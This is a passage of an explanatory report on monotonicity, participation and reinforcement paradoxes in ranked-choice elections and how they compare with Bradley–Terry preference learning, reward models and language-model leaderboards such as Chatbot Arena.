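French voters choose one candidate rather than ranking them, and if nobody has a majority, the top two meet in a second round two weeks later. Because they had no rankings to work from, Keskin and his coauthors had to proceed in two steps. They first asked whether the winner could have taken enough first-round votes from other candidates to face a different opponent, without reaching 50 percent. This was possible in eight of the ten elections from 1965 to 2017. They then used opinion polls and political studies to judge whether that opponent could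 have won, and found this plausible only in 2002 and 2007.

In the 2002 runoff, Jacques Chirac faced the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen, who had finished less than one percentage point ahead of the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin. If Chirac had won over enough of Le Pen's voters in the first round, he would have faced Jospin, a far stronger opponent. All three had less than a quarter of the vote. The threshold of a quarter doesn't apply with 16 candidates and no transfers before the runoff, which may help explain why so many French elections passed the first step.

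### What the theoretical models assume

In impartial culture, the simplest model of random voting, each voter independently picks one of the six possible rankings of three candidates, all equally likely. Miller reports simulations by Warren Smith in which 12.2 percent of such elections were open to an upward failure and 5.0 percent to a downward one.

This model produces near-ties because each candidate's expected share of first preferences is a third, and random differences average out in a large electorate. With as many voters as in the last stage at Perth City South, a candidate's share would typically be within about 0.6 percentage points of a third, and nobody would win a majority in the first round. By contrast, 98 of the 135 elections in Graham-Squire and Zayatz's sample ended in the first round.

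Under a second model, impartial anonymous culture, every possible set of totals for the six rankings is equally likely. This makes lopsided results more common, and Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg calculated that 4.5 percent of elections are open to an upward failure and 2.0 percent to a downward one. Morton instead makes every split of the first preferences equally likely, which produces a first-round majority in three-quarters of elections and lowers the rates to 2.1 and 1.05 percent. He still considers these rates too high for real elections, where serious three-candidate contests are less common than in his model.

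Miller generated three sets of 256,000 elections, in which the candidates' average support was equal but varied by different amounts from one election to the next. Upward failures were possible in 31.2 percent of elections in the set with the least variation and 10.2 percent in the set with the most. Among elections with a similar share for the third-placed candidate, the rates were much the same in all three sets. Upward failures were possible in 10 to 15 percent of elections when that share was just above the threshold of a quarter, and in about 45 percent of the closest contests.

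One way to compare the models is to measure separately how often all three candidates pass the threshold and how often an upward failure is possible when they do. The same two rates can be calculated from Miller's English data.

| Elections | All three above a quarter | Upward failure possible | Rate among those above a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Nearly 100% | 12.2% | 12% |
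| Miller's simulations, medium variation | 69.0% | 16.4% | 24% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 13.3% | 4.5% | 34% |
| Morton's model | 6.3% | 2.1% | 34% |
| English constituencies | 4.2% | 1.4% | 33% |

In the last three rows, the overall rate falls by more than two-thirds while the rate among competitive contests hardly changes. Impartial anonymous culture and Morton's model treat second preferences the same way and differ only in how they spread first preferences, so the gap between their overall rates comes almost entirely from the number of close contests. Using an election rate as a base rate therefore means assuming something about how often three candidates are close.

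The agreement with England is partly luck, because the rate among competitive contests depends on second preferences. When Miller assigned these at random to the English results, the rate fell from 33 to 9.8 percent. When he assumed that every Labour and Conservative voter ranked the Liberal Democrats second, it rose to 50.9 percent. Second preferences also help explain the low rate under impartial culture, where they split almost evenly, so a candidate who trails on first preferences tends to trail head to head as well.

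Instead of using random rankings, spatial models place voters and candidates on a map of opinions, and voters prefer the candidates nearest to them. Miller reports that Ornstein and Norman used a two-dimensional map on which three candidates competed for first preferences. Depending on the setup, an upward failure was possible in 0.7 to 51 percent of all elections and in 15 to 51 percent of competitive ones. Morton notes that the elections produced by a range of spatial models also cluster around a three-way tie. In a model that Plassmann and Tideman designed to resemble actual elections, a monotonicity failure was possible in only about 1 percent of elections.

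These results all concern elections with three candidates. McCune and Graham-Squire cite a model in which the share of elections with a failure, defined more broadly, approaches 100 percent as the number of candidates grows. More candidates mean more rounds, and a change in any round might reverse the result. But Scottish contests typically had six to eight candidates, and their upward failure rate was about 2 percent, so extra candidates probably add little risk unless they have substantial support.

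McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, allowed for short ballots when comparing models with real elections, though they studied a different weakness of IRV. They added ballots with only one name to some simulations, and filled in the missing preferences on such ballots in real data from Australia, Scotland and the United States. Weak candidates seldom won in the real elections or under most models, but under some spatial models they won more than 20 percent of the time, most often in extremely polarized electorates.

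### Whether rarity settles the matter

FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV* argues that the defect has "little if any real world impact," partly because the candidate loses when a rival's decline changes the opponent in the final, not because of the votes gained. The Perth figures support this. If the 151 Leitch-only voters had stayed at home instead of switching to Coates, Coates would have lost to Barrett by 495 votes instead of 344. But when the same people vote, a candidate can gain first preferences only by taking them from rivals, so a campaign that gains them also risks changing the opponent in the final.

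FairVote also calls the usual examples unrealistic. In the one it discusses, ten voters have to skip their second choice and move their last choice to the top. But a smaller change would have been enough in Minneapolis in 2021, where Worlobah would have lost if 456 voters who ranked Arab first and Worlobah second had swapped the two.

Its practical argument is stronger. Voters could hardly exploit a failure on purpose, and too large a swing could defeat their own candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune agree, and cite Alaska, where the same three candidates ran again three months after the August election, along with a fourth who received less than 2 percent of the vote. Voters could use the August results as an ideal poll, yet few seem to have changed their rankings strategically. Palin again finished ahead of Begich and lost to Peltola.

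However, a monotonicity failure can occur without anyone planning it. Miller describes a candidate who is on course to win, makes a last effort to persuade more voters, and loses because the effort succeeds.

Miller's main reply to the argument that failures are rare is that overall rates are low because they count many contests in which a failure was impossible. Supporters of IRV also recommend it because it lets people vote for a third candidate without wasting their vote. If they are right, there will be more close three-way contests, and therefore more failures, than past elections suggest. Morton, whose paper draws on long experience of Australian elections, still expects such contests to be uncommon. The American record can't yet settle this. Three of the four known upward failures date from 2021 or 2022, but so do more than a third of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune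 searched.

*(non)Monotonicity and Instant Runoff Voting*, a page on a website critical of IRV, claims that failures are already common, at close to the rate in random models. This is hard to reconcile with the three upward failures found in 182 elections without a first-round majority, where impartial culture would predict about 22. The claim is more plausible for contests in which all three candidates pass the one-quarter threshold.

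Morton also questions whether failures deserve separate concern. An upward failure is possible in a three-candidate contest only if the third-placed candidate would have beaten the winner head to head. Either that candidate would also have beaten the other rival, as in Burlington and Alaska, or there is a cycle, as in Minneapolis. In a cycle, any winner would lose head to head to another candidate, whatever the voting rule. On this view, a monotonicity failure mostly shows that the voters had no clear favorite. That seems fair for Minneapolis, but less so for Alaska, where one candidate would have beaten both rivals.

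Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, tested five versions of the Borda count, which gives candidates points according to their position on each ballot, on 421 American elections. None of the five can have a monotonicity failure, but voters could more often get a better result than under IRV by ranking fewer candidates or by insincerely putting a compromise candidate first. FairVote had warned that such methods tend to defeat candidates with majority support, but Fox and Bruyns found this rare or absent, depending on the version.

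Graham-Squire and McCune consider monotonicity failures of little practical concern but add that a single one can have large consequences. After the 2009 election in Burlington, local activists found a failure in the ballot data, and the resulting controversy helped to end the city's use of IRV. Burlington replaced it with a first round and a separate runoff, which Miller says has the same problem in a less visible form.

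## Adding ballots and merging counts

No-show failures are the closest match so far to a developer gathering more comparisons, but researchers find them by removing ballots. McCune instead added ballots to 1,100 Scottish elections, the earlier 1,079 plus 21 from 2007.

He looked for two kinds of involvement paradox. In the negative kind, adding ballots that rank a losing candidate last makes that candidate win. In the positive kind, adding ballots that rank a winner first makes that winner lose. He found the negative kind in 99 elections, or 9.0 percent (95 percent interval 7.5 to 10.8), and the positive kind in two, or 0.18 percent (0.05 to 0.7). Both of those elections also had the negative kind.

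### The Isle of Bute by-election

In 2021, five candidates stood for a single council seat on the Isle of Bute. Two were eliminated early in the count, which left Findlay, McCabe and Gillies. The table shows the rest of the count, and how it would have gone with extra voters who ranked Gillies first, McCabe second and Findlay last.

| Ballots | Votes (Findlay, McCabe, Gillies) | Drops out next | Final round | Winner |
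|---|---|---|---|---|
| As cast | 701, 564, 539 | Gillies | McCabe 772, Findlay 767 | McCabe |
| 26 added | 701, 564, 565 | McCabe | Findlay 788, Gillies 775 | Findlay |
| 40 added | 701, 564, 579 | McCabe | Gillies 789, Findlay 788 | Gillies |

Adding 26 such voters puts Gillies one vote ahead of McCabe, who is eliminated. McCabe could have beaten Findlay, but Gillies loses to Findlay, the candidate these voters like least. The paradox occurs with 26 to 38 of these ballots. With 39, Gillies ties with Findlay in the final round, and with 40 Gillies wins.

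If those 26 people had really voted, the election would have had a no-show failure, because they would have got their second choice by staying at home. McCune could add whatever ballots he needed, whereas a search for no-show failures can only remove ballots that people cast. This difference probably explains much of the gap between his 9.0 percent and the 3.6 percent rate for no-show failures in Scotland.

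The gap also appears in one-seat elections. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) examined 361 of them from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association, each reduced to its last three candidates. Twelve (3.3 percent) had a negative involvement paradox. The same elections had five known upward failures, three downward failures and two no-show failures.

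With three candidates, only a candidate who led on first preferences and then lost the final round can benefit from added ballots that rank them last. Those ballots have to rank the third-placed candidate first, so that the original winner drops out instead. The third-placed candidate doesn't need the quarter of first preferences that an upward failure requires, since the new ballots supply the missing votes. In Ward 8 of Minneapolis in 2023, White had 668 of 7,899 first preferences. If 3,000 more people had ranked White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last, Jenkins would have dropped out and Stevenson would have won in Jenkins's place.

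The leader on first preferences lost in only 26 of the 361 elections, and 12 of those 26 had the paradox. McCune and Wilson point out that in those 12, the leader could have won if more voters who opposed the leader had turned out. Supporters of IRV often praise it for being able to overturn a first-round lead.

### Why extra first preferences are safe under IRV

The positive kind can't occur under IRV. A ballot stays with its first choice as long as that candidate is in the contest. If new voters rank the winner first, the winner has more votes than before in every round, and each rival's count is unchanged. The rivals therefore drop out in the same order, and the winner still wins.

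Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, note that several well-known rules have the opposite weakness to IRV. Under these rules, a winner can lose when new voters rank that candidate first, but not when existing voters move that candidate up.

With several seats, the proof no longer works, because extra ballots can raise the quota. In the Rutherglen Central and North ward in 2022, the quota was 1,270, and Lennon (Labour) reached exactly 1,270 in the second round, with no surplus to transfer. Four more ballots would have raised the quota to 1,271. Lennon would then have reached it a round later, after gaining 127 votes from the next candidate eliminated, and had a surplus of 126. Most of that surplus would have gone to McGinty, also Labour, putting McGinty 10.7 votes ahead of Fox instead of 12.5 behind. Fox would have been eliminated instead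 of McGinty, and McGinty would have beaten Cowan, one of the actual winners, by 1,044 votes to 919.

All of this happens even if the four new voters rank Cowan first and McGinty last. The only other positive case, in Edinburgh's Inverleith ward in 2022, works similarly.

### No limit on how much is added

In 2022, 8,072 people voted in the Bishopbriggs North and Campsie ward, and four of the eight candidates won seats. Williamson (SNP) won one of them, and was 163 votes ahead of Pews (Liberal Democrat) when Pews was eliminated. Pews would have taken Williamson's seat if 483 more people had voted and all had ranked Hendry first, Williamson third and Pews last.

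On the ballots as cast, Hendry (Conservative) reached the quota only after Pews was eliminated. With 483 more first preferences, Hendry reaches it at once and has a surplus to transfer. That surplus comes from all of Hendry's ballots, old and new, and the existing ballots strongly favour Pews over Williamson as the next choice, with 801 ranking Pews immediately after Hendry and 47 ranking Williamson there.

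The result depends on the exact number of added ballots. With 482, Williamson keeps the seat by about seven votes, but with 483, Pews takes it by about 61. The 483rd ballot raises the quota by one, so another candidate, McDiarmid, just misses it and passes it a round later, with a surplus that helps Pews more than Williamson. The paradox then persists until more than 4,329 ballots are added, which is over half the original electorate.

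Involvement rates count an election no matter how many ballots must be added to produce a failure. A 2012 election in Cromarty Firth, where one extra ballot would have been enough, counts the same as one in the Forth ward of Edinburgh, where it would have taken 1,002. Of the 99 elections in McCune's list, 18 need 20 or fewer ballots, half need 71 or more, and ten need more than 500. Counting only those that need 20 or fewer would lower the rate from 9.0 to about 1.6 percent. That figure is rough because McCune chose ballots that made each result look as strange as possible, and a smaller number of different ballots might be enough.

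The definition also doesn't depend on how likely the new voters are to exist. In Bishopbriggs, 483 absent voters are unlikely to have all shared one ranking of eight candidates. If 483 more of Hendry's supporters had turned out and voted like the existing ones, many would have ranked Pews second, and it would not be paradoxical for Pews to gain from their votes. The 9 percent is therefore not the chance that higher turnout would produce such a paradox.

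The count may be too low even as a count of possible cases. For a given candidate, McCune's program added ballots naming only that candidate, one at a time, until the number of such ballots had doubled. Whenever the winners changed, he tried to extend the added ballots into full rankings that produced a paradox. In 31 other elections, the winners changed but he could not find such rankings.

Holliday and Pacuit suggest a measure closer to what a developer would want to know. They draw a simulated election together with a group of voters of a set size, and check how that group's ballots affect the result. Since most single votes change nothing, they also compare the rate of failures with the chance that a voter makes any candidate lose at all. A low overall rate can look more serious in this comparison, because under some rules much of a voter's power to change the result works against that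 voter's own favorite.

### Winning both groups and losing the whole

Officials can also add ballots in bulk by combining the votes of two areas. A reinforcement paradox occurs if a candidate wins in each of two groups of ballots but loses when the groups are combined. The 2022 Alaska Senate race in District E has one, even though no upward failure was possible there. In their study of this paradox, McCune and Wilson divided the race's ballots into two groups. Holland wins in each group but loses when they are combined.

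| Ballots | First preferences (Giessel, Holland, Cacy) | Drops out first | Final round | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group (1,614) | 624, 504, 486 | Cacy | Holland 737, Giessel 735 | Holland |
| Larger group (15,095) | 5,029, 5,031, 5,035 | Giessel | Holland 6,887, Cacy 6,337 | Holland |
| All ballots (16,709) | 5,653, 5,535, 5,521 | Cacy | Giessel 7,883, Holland 5,953 | Giessel |

Holland wins both groups when the ballots are split one way. Holland's margin in the smaller group is two votes. In the larger group, Giessel would have easily beaten Holland in a final round, but comes last by two votes and is eliminated before it. When the groups are combined, Giessel reaches the final round and wins. A different split of the same ballots makes Cacy the winner of both groups.

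The paradox can occur only if the two groups eliminate different candidates. If Cacy came last in both groups, Cacy would also come last overall, the two groups' final-round totals would add up to the combined totals, and whoever won both groups would win the combined count. The paradox also cannot occur if one candidate has a majority of all first preferences, because that candidate must have a majority in at least one of the groups.

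McCune and Wilson worked out the exact conditions under which such a split exists, so they could test an election without trying splits one by one. When every possible set of totals for complete ballots is equally likely, 24.9 percent of three-candidate elections have a suitable split, as do 56.8 percent of those without a first-round majority. In a spatial model with voters and candidates on a single line, the overall rate is 16.6 percent. Under impartial culture, almost every election has such a split.

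They then tested 416 real one-seat elections, again reduced to the last three candidates. A suitable split existed in 103 of them, or 24.8 percent. This rate matches the first model's mostly by coincidence, because two differences offset each other. First-round majorities were less common in the real contests than in the model, which by itself would raise the rate. But only 37.6 percent of the real contests without a majority had a suitable split, compared with 56.8 percent in the model. Among the 132 elections that originally had only three candidates, the rate was 14.4 percent.

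To see whether the results depended on a few ballots, McCune and Wilson drew 1,000 random samples from each election, usually of 1,001 ballots, and tested every sample. The paradox appeared in 25.0 percent of all 416,000 samples. About half of the 103 elections kept the paradox in at least 90 percent of their samples. But it appeared in only about a third of the samples from Ward 7 of Minneapolis in 2023, where the third candidate had just 3.6 percent of the first preferences.

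### Natural splits and random ones

An election counts as susceptible if any split of its voters would produce the paradox. The split in the Alaska example was chosen to produce it, with two-vote margins where they were needed, and there is no sign that the 1,614 voters in the smaller group have anything else in common. McCune and Wilson accept that such cases are less concerning than one in which a candidate wins both the north and the south of a city but loses the city as a whole.

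Of the 304 American elections with a known precinct for each ballot, nine (3.0 percent) had a suitable split that kept every precinct whole. Of the 84 where larger districts could also be kept whole, only one (1.2 percent) had a suitable split. Even these groups may not be natural ones, because a group can combine precincts from opposite ends of a city.

Some of the splits make geographic sense. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, Resnick won the two northernmost precincts combined and the other 14 combined, but lost the election. In Alaska's special election for the US House that year, Begich wins both groups under hundreds of ways of dividing the state's districts in two, but McCune and Wilson could not find one in which both groups were connected areas.

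Earlier researchers concluded that the paradox was very rare. Plassmann and Tideman simulated two separate electorates, merged them, and checked whether a candidate who had won both lost the combined count. According to McCune and Wilson, this happened about 0.02 percent of the time with at least 1,000 voters. Courtin and colleagues took a similar approach, also found very low rates, and advised against undue worry. McCune and Wilson expect that they would get similarly small figures if they split each real election at random.

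Plassmann and Tideman's rate applies to groups already formed by chance, while the 24.8 percent applies to groups that somebody could choose after seeing the ballots. Plassmann and Tideman's rate is therefore closer to the case of a developer who pools two existing sets of comparisons. But both of their electorates came from the same model, and two sets of human judgments may differ much more than those electorates did.

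### Rules that add up points

Positional scoring rules never produce a reinforcement paradox. These rules give each candidate a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, and the candidate with the most points wins. First-past-the-post voting gives one point for first place and none for any other. The Borda count, with three candidates, gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. A candidate who has the most points in each of two groups also has the most when the groups' points are added together.

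Young proved in 1975 that, with no limit on the number of possible voters, a ranking-based rule that meets three conditions has this property if and only if it is a positional scoring rule. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives the conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, it must treat all candidates alike, and any group of voters, if copied enough times, must outweigh any other fixed group, which can then at most break ties. Without the third condition, the only other rules that qualify are those that break ties in one scoring rule with another.

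The theorem therefore excludes IRV and every rule that always elects a candidate who beats each rival head to head, when there is one. Brandt and colleagues show the second exclusion with an example of nine voters. In a group of six, two rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. The group has no clear favorite, but the rule must choose somebody, and the labels can be arranged so that A is a winner. In a second group, two voters rank A, C, B and one ranks C, A, B, so A beats both rivals and wins there too. Among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by five votes to four, so the rule must elect C.

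*Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) extends Young's result to ballots that leave some candidates unranked. Scoring rules that give more points for higher places also avoid both involvement paradoxes, because a ballot never gives a candidate more points than another candidate it ranks higher. These results are relevant to preference learning because the simplest Bradley–Terry scores are closely related to Borda points.

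### One record, many rates

The rates below come from different sets of elections, so small differences between them mean little. The "any split" and "added ballots" rows count elections in which a suitable split or set of ballots could exist.

| Event | Elections | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate wins two random electorates but loses when they merge | Simulated, one seat | About 0.02% |
| Added ballots rank a winner first, and that winner loses | 1,100 Scottish | 0.18% |
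| A loser wins both groups, any split that keeps districts whole | 84 American, one seat | 1.2% |
| Up to 20 added ballots rank a loser last, and that loser wins | 1,100 Scottish | About 1.6% |
| Upward failure | 1,079 Scottish | 2.1% |
| A loser wins both groups, any split that keeps precincts whole | 304 American, one seat | 3.0% |
| Any number of added ballots rank a loser last, and that loser wins | 361, one seat | 3.3% |
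| No-show failure | 1,079 Scottish | 3.6% |
| Any number of added ballots rank a loser last, and that loser wins | 1,100 Scottish | 9.0% |
| A loser wins both groups, any split | 416, one seat | 24.8% |
| A loser wins both groups, any split, no first-round majority | 274, one seat | 37.6% |

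## Bradley–Terry scores with a separate score for each item

In the simplest learned model, each item has its own score, and verdicts on one item affect another's score only through the comparisons that link them. This is the closest preference learning comes to counting votes. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* that models of this kind are monotonic, so their rate of monotonicity failure is zero regardless of how often STV fails.

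### Fitting the scores

The fitted scores are the ones that minimize

loss = (sum of squared scores) ÷ 2σ² + sum of −log P over all comparisons

The first part comes from a Gaussian prior, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve around zero with variance σ². This part pulls every score toward zero, more strongly when σ² is small. Without it, an item that had won all its comparisons would have an infinite score. The second part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

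The loss is shaped like a bowl, so exactly one set of scores minimizes it. At that point its slope is zero, which gives a simple rule for each item:

score = σ² × (actual wins − expected wins)

An item's expected wins are the sum of the model's probabilities that it wins each of its comparisons. Because one item's win is another's loss, the scores always add up to zero.

The 2023 paper also covers graded verdicts. The developer chooses how verdicts would be distributed if two items were equally good, and that choice determines the rest of the model. A comparison with verdict *r* adds Φ(*d*) − *rd* to the loss, where *d* is the score gap and Φ is a convex function that depends on the chosen distribution. If the distribution is a coin flip between two verdicts, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Tournesol, a platform whose contributors compare videos to decide which it should recommend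 more often, uses a model from this family. Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the association behind Tournesol.

### One added comparison

Suppose σ² is 1 and there are three verdicts: B beat A, B beat C, and A beat C. Somebody then judges A better than B.

| Item | Wins before | Expected | Score | Wins after | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
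| B | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.59 |

A's score rises to equal B's. B still has two wins, but from three comparisons instead of two, so its score falls. C's score rises by about 0.005, although nobody has judged C again. This happens because the model predicted a closer contest between C and A than between C and B, which makes C's score depend more on A's than on B's. A's lead over C still grows, from 0.59 to 0.88.

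### Why the preferred item always gains

To prove that this always happens, the 2025 paper by Fageot and colleagues introduces the new comparison gradually, raising its weight in the loss from zero to one. Each small increase in weight pushes *a* up and *b* down by equal amounts, and the scores settle at a new minimum. For every item *i*, the resulting changes satisfy

change(*i*) ÷ σ² + sum over *j* of link(*i*, *j*) × [change(*i*) − change(*j*)] = push(*i*)

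The push is 1 − P(*a* beats *b*) for *a*, the negative of that for *b*, and zero for every other item. The link between two items is never negative. It is the number of times people have compared them, multiplied by P(1 − P), where P is the chance that one beats the other.

The coefficients of these equations form a matrix, and multiplying its inverse by the pushes gives the changes. Apart from the 1 ÷ σ² terms, the matrix is the Laplacian of the network of comparisons, which also describes how heat spreads. Fageot and colleagues liken a comparison to a heat pump that moves heat from *b* to *a*. Some of that heat then spreads to the items linked to them.

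At least one item's score must rise, because the changes add up to zero and are not all zero. For the item that rises the most, every term on the left of its equation is zero or more, and the first is above zero, so this item must have received a positive push. Only *a* received one, so *a* rises, and no other item rises by more. The same reasoning shows that no item falls by more than *b*.

The original theorem covered only changes to existing verdicts, with at most one comparison for each pair. The 2025 paper extended it to added and repeated comparisons. Both papers proved only that *a*'s own score never falls. Bareilles and colleagues used much the same argument as above to prove the stronger result that *a*'s score never falls relative to any third item's.

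The stronger result rules out an upward failure like those in elections. In the invented election of 29 voters, A gained votes from B and then lost to C. A guarantee about A's score alone would still allow C's score to rise more and overtake it. Bareilles and colleagues also show that if a system chooses items with probabilities proportional to e^score, *a*'s probability can't fall either.

A single added verdict changes every score by less than σ², because the push in the equation is always less than 1. Fageot, Farhadkhani and their coauthors prove a similar limit for graded verdicts if the scale has a maximum. They consider this limit important for online platforms, where people often click the wrong button.

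### When the scores follow a count of wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry scores rank items in the same order as the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. They define an item's Borda count as its average chance of being preferred to the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and no restrictions on the scores.

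In the fitted model, an item's actual wins equal its expected wins plus its score divided by σ². If people have compared every pair equally often, an item with a higher score also has more expected wins, so it must have more actual wins. Ranking the items by score then gives exactly the same order as ranking them by wins, even with little data.

A ballot that ranks three candidates compares each pair once, and the number of comparisons a candidate wins equals their Borda points from that ballot. The table counts these wins for the 29-voter election and for the three changes that produced failures under IRV.

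| Ballots | Wins (A, B, C) | First under Bradley–Terry | Winner under IRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| As cast | 26, 33, 28 | B | A |
| Five of B's voters move A from last to first | 36, 28, 23 | A | C |
| Two of B's voters put C above B | 26, 31, 30 | B | B |
| Five of B's voters stay at home | 26, 23, 23 | A | C |

The five voters who made A lose under IRV lift A from last place to first under Bradley–Terry. Each of them gives A two more wins and adds none for any other candidate, which is also why the Borda count is monotonic. Demoting B shrinks B's lead. If five of B's voters stay home, A comes first instead of B, so those voters did better by voting.

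Real comparisons are seldom so evenly spread. An item that has mostly faced weak opponents will have an inflated number of wins. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this and a simple count does not, so the two can rank items differently. Merging two evenly spread data sets can't produce a reinforcement paradox, because the wins add up, but there is no such guarantee for uneven ones. The monotonicity theorem still holds regardless of how people chose the pairs.

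The match with Borda also depends on letting each score take any value. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that when scores must come from a polynomial of limited degree, the best fit can rank a response above one that every voter prefers to it.

### What monotonicity leaves unprotected

The Borda count has weaknesses that IRV lacks. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across the five people's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven, blue six and green two. Red therefore comes first under Borda, although a majority likes blue best and IRV would elect it in the first round. Without green, blue would have beaten red by three to two.

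Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the two supporters of red actually prefer blue to green. If they say so, blue wins eight to seven. If they pretend to prefer green to blue, red wins seven to six. They can help red by insincerely ranking its main rival last, even though monotonicity ensures that they can't hurt red by supporting it.

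### Leaderboards that depend on a few votes

Even under a monotonic rule, a few votes against a leader that is barely ahead will put another item first, as in any close election.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, measured this on leaderboards that use the Bradley–Terry model. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, people submit a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the scores. In their data, dropping two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first.

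| Data | Comparisons | Dropped to change the leader | Share | Leader unchanged after losing a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77 of 100 trials |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 100 of 100 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100 of 100 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 100 of 100 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100 of 100 |
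| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 100 of 100 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | 100 of 100 |

The researchers refitted the scores each time, so every change of leader in the table is real. However, their search could miss smaller sets of votes, so changing the leader may take even fewer votes than the table shows.

The two Chatbot Arena votes involved a close race between two versions of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which version was originally ahead, but its appendix lists both votes as losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. By monotonicity, removing a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have started second and moved up when the votes were removed. The researchers also showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which judged in both cases that a typical user would have preferred the GPT-4 answer.

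Chatbot Arena's formula has no Gaussian prior and fixes the score of one model. The proof still works for the gaps between scores, as long as the comparisons link all the models and a best fit exists. Huang and colleagues' results on Chatbot Arena agree with the proof. Whenever they pushed a model out of the top group, the votes they had dropped were ones it had won, and whenever they moved a model in, the dropped votes were ones it had lost.

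Votes between two models can also change the order of two others. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and coauthors, who moved a model up Chatbot Arena's ranking by adding rigged votes that didn't involve it. This is consistent with the theorem, because a comparison between *a* and *b* also shifts the scores of items linked to them. The change in ranking is not a monotonicity failure, since nobody expressed more or less support for the model that moved.

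The 0.003 percent is a worst case, found by choosing which votes to remove after seeing their effect, much as researchers chose which ballots to change in their election searches. Removing votes at random is far less likely to change the leader. The Chatbot Arena leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials that removed a random 1 percent of votes (about 575), and in 97 of 100 trials that removed 0.1 percent.

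Narrow margins explain much of the fragility. When the researchers removed every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes instead of two. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it required dropping 63. MT-bench was much less fragile, perhaps because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models.

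In a close election, a few votes are more likely to decide the result, and extra support for a candidate is more likely to hurt that candidate. With a separate Bradley–Terry score for each item, a few comparisons can still decide the result, but extra support for an item can't hurt it.

### Combining comparisons with ratings

Many platforms collect both comparisons and ratings, such as stars or likes. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a model called SCoRa. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score marks the line between a favorable and an unfavorable rating. The model learns this score along with the scores of the real items.

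The SCoRa paper proves that strengthening a comparison with *b* in favor of *a* never shrinks *a*'s lead over *b*, and that raising a rating of *a* never shrinks *a*'s lead over the imaginary item. The results cover only these gaps because SCoRa also allows items to share features. If every item has a separate score, the imaginary item is one more item in the network, and the earlier argument shows that *a* gains on every other item too.

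As with graded comparisons, adding a favorable rating can lower an item's score relative to the imaginary item's, because the new rating helps only if it is higher than the model predicted.

In simulations, a mix of ratings and comparisons sometimes worked much better than either alone. In one case, the correlation between estimated and true scores, with extra weight on the best items, rose from about 0.6 to over 0.9. But the researchers had looked for a setting that would favor a mix, and in their simpler simulations comparisons alone did slightly better.

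### Items that nobody has compared

The drawback of this guarantee is that an item nobody has compared gets an average score. It has no wins and no expected wins, so its score is zero, which is the average because the scores add up to zero. In the three-item example, a new item D would rank above C before anyone had compared it with anything.

This problem is minor for a leaderboard, where a few dozen models each take part in many comparisons, but serious for a language model, where the number of separate scores would grow exponentially with text length, as Bareilles and colleagues note. Reward models avoid it by scoring responses on shared features, but the proof no longer covers these models in general.

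## Reward models that score items by shared features

When responses share features, a comparison can lower the score of the response it favors. Fageot and colleagues show that this can happen even in a linear model, where a response's score is a weighted sum of its features.

### How a preferred response loses its lead

Their example has two features and three responses: *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (2, 0) and *c* = (0, 1). Suppose the first feature measures jargon, so that *a* contains some, *b* twice as much and *c* none. When somebody judges *a* better than *b*, the model can fit this judgment only by lowering the weight on jargon. This lowers *b*'s score most, but it also lowers *a*'s, while *c*'s stays the same.

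The change can cost *a* first place. Suppose the weights are −0.10 and −0.15. Then *a* scores −0.10, *c* −0.15 and *b* −0.20, so *a* leads. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, called gradient steps, that reduce the loss. For one comparison, a step changes the weights by

step size × (1 − P(*a* beats *b*)) × (features of *a* − features of *b*)

The model gives *a* a 52.5 percent chance of beating *b*. With a step size of 0.2, the weights change by 0.2 × 0.475 × (−1, 0), which lowers the first weight by 0.095 to −0.195. Now *a* scores −0.195 and *c* leads with −0.15.

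Refitting the whole model can have the same effect. Suppose *a* won all three comparisons in the data, two against *b* and one against *c*. With the same penalty on large weights as for separate scores (σ² = 1), *a* comes first. If *a* then beats *b* a third time, *c* comes first, although its only comparison was a loss to *a*.

| Model | *a* | *b* | *c* | First |
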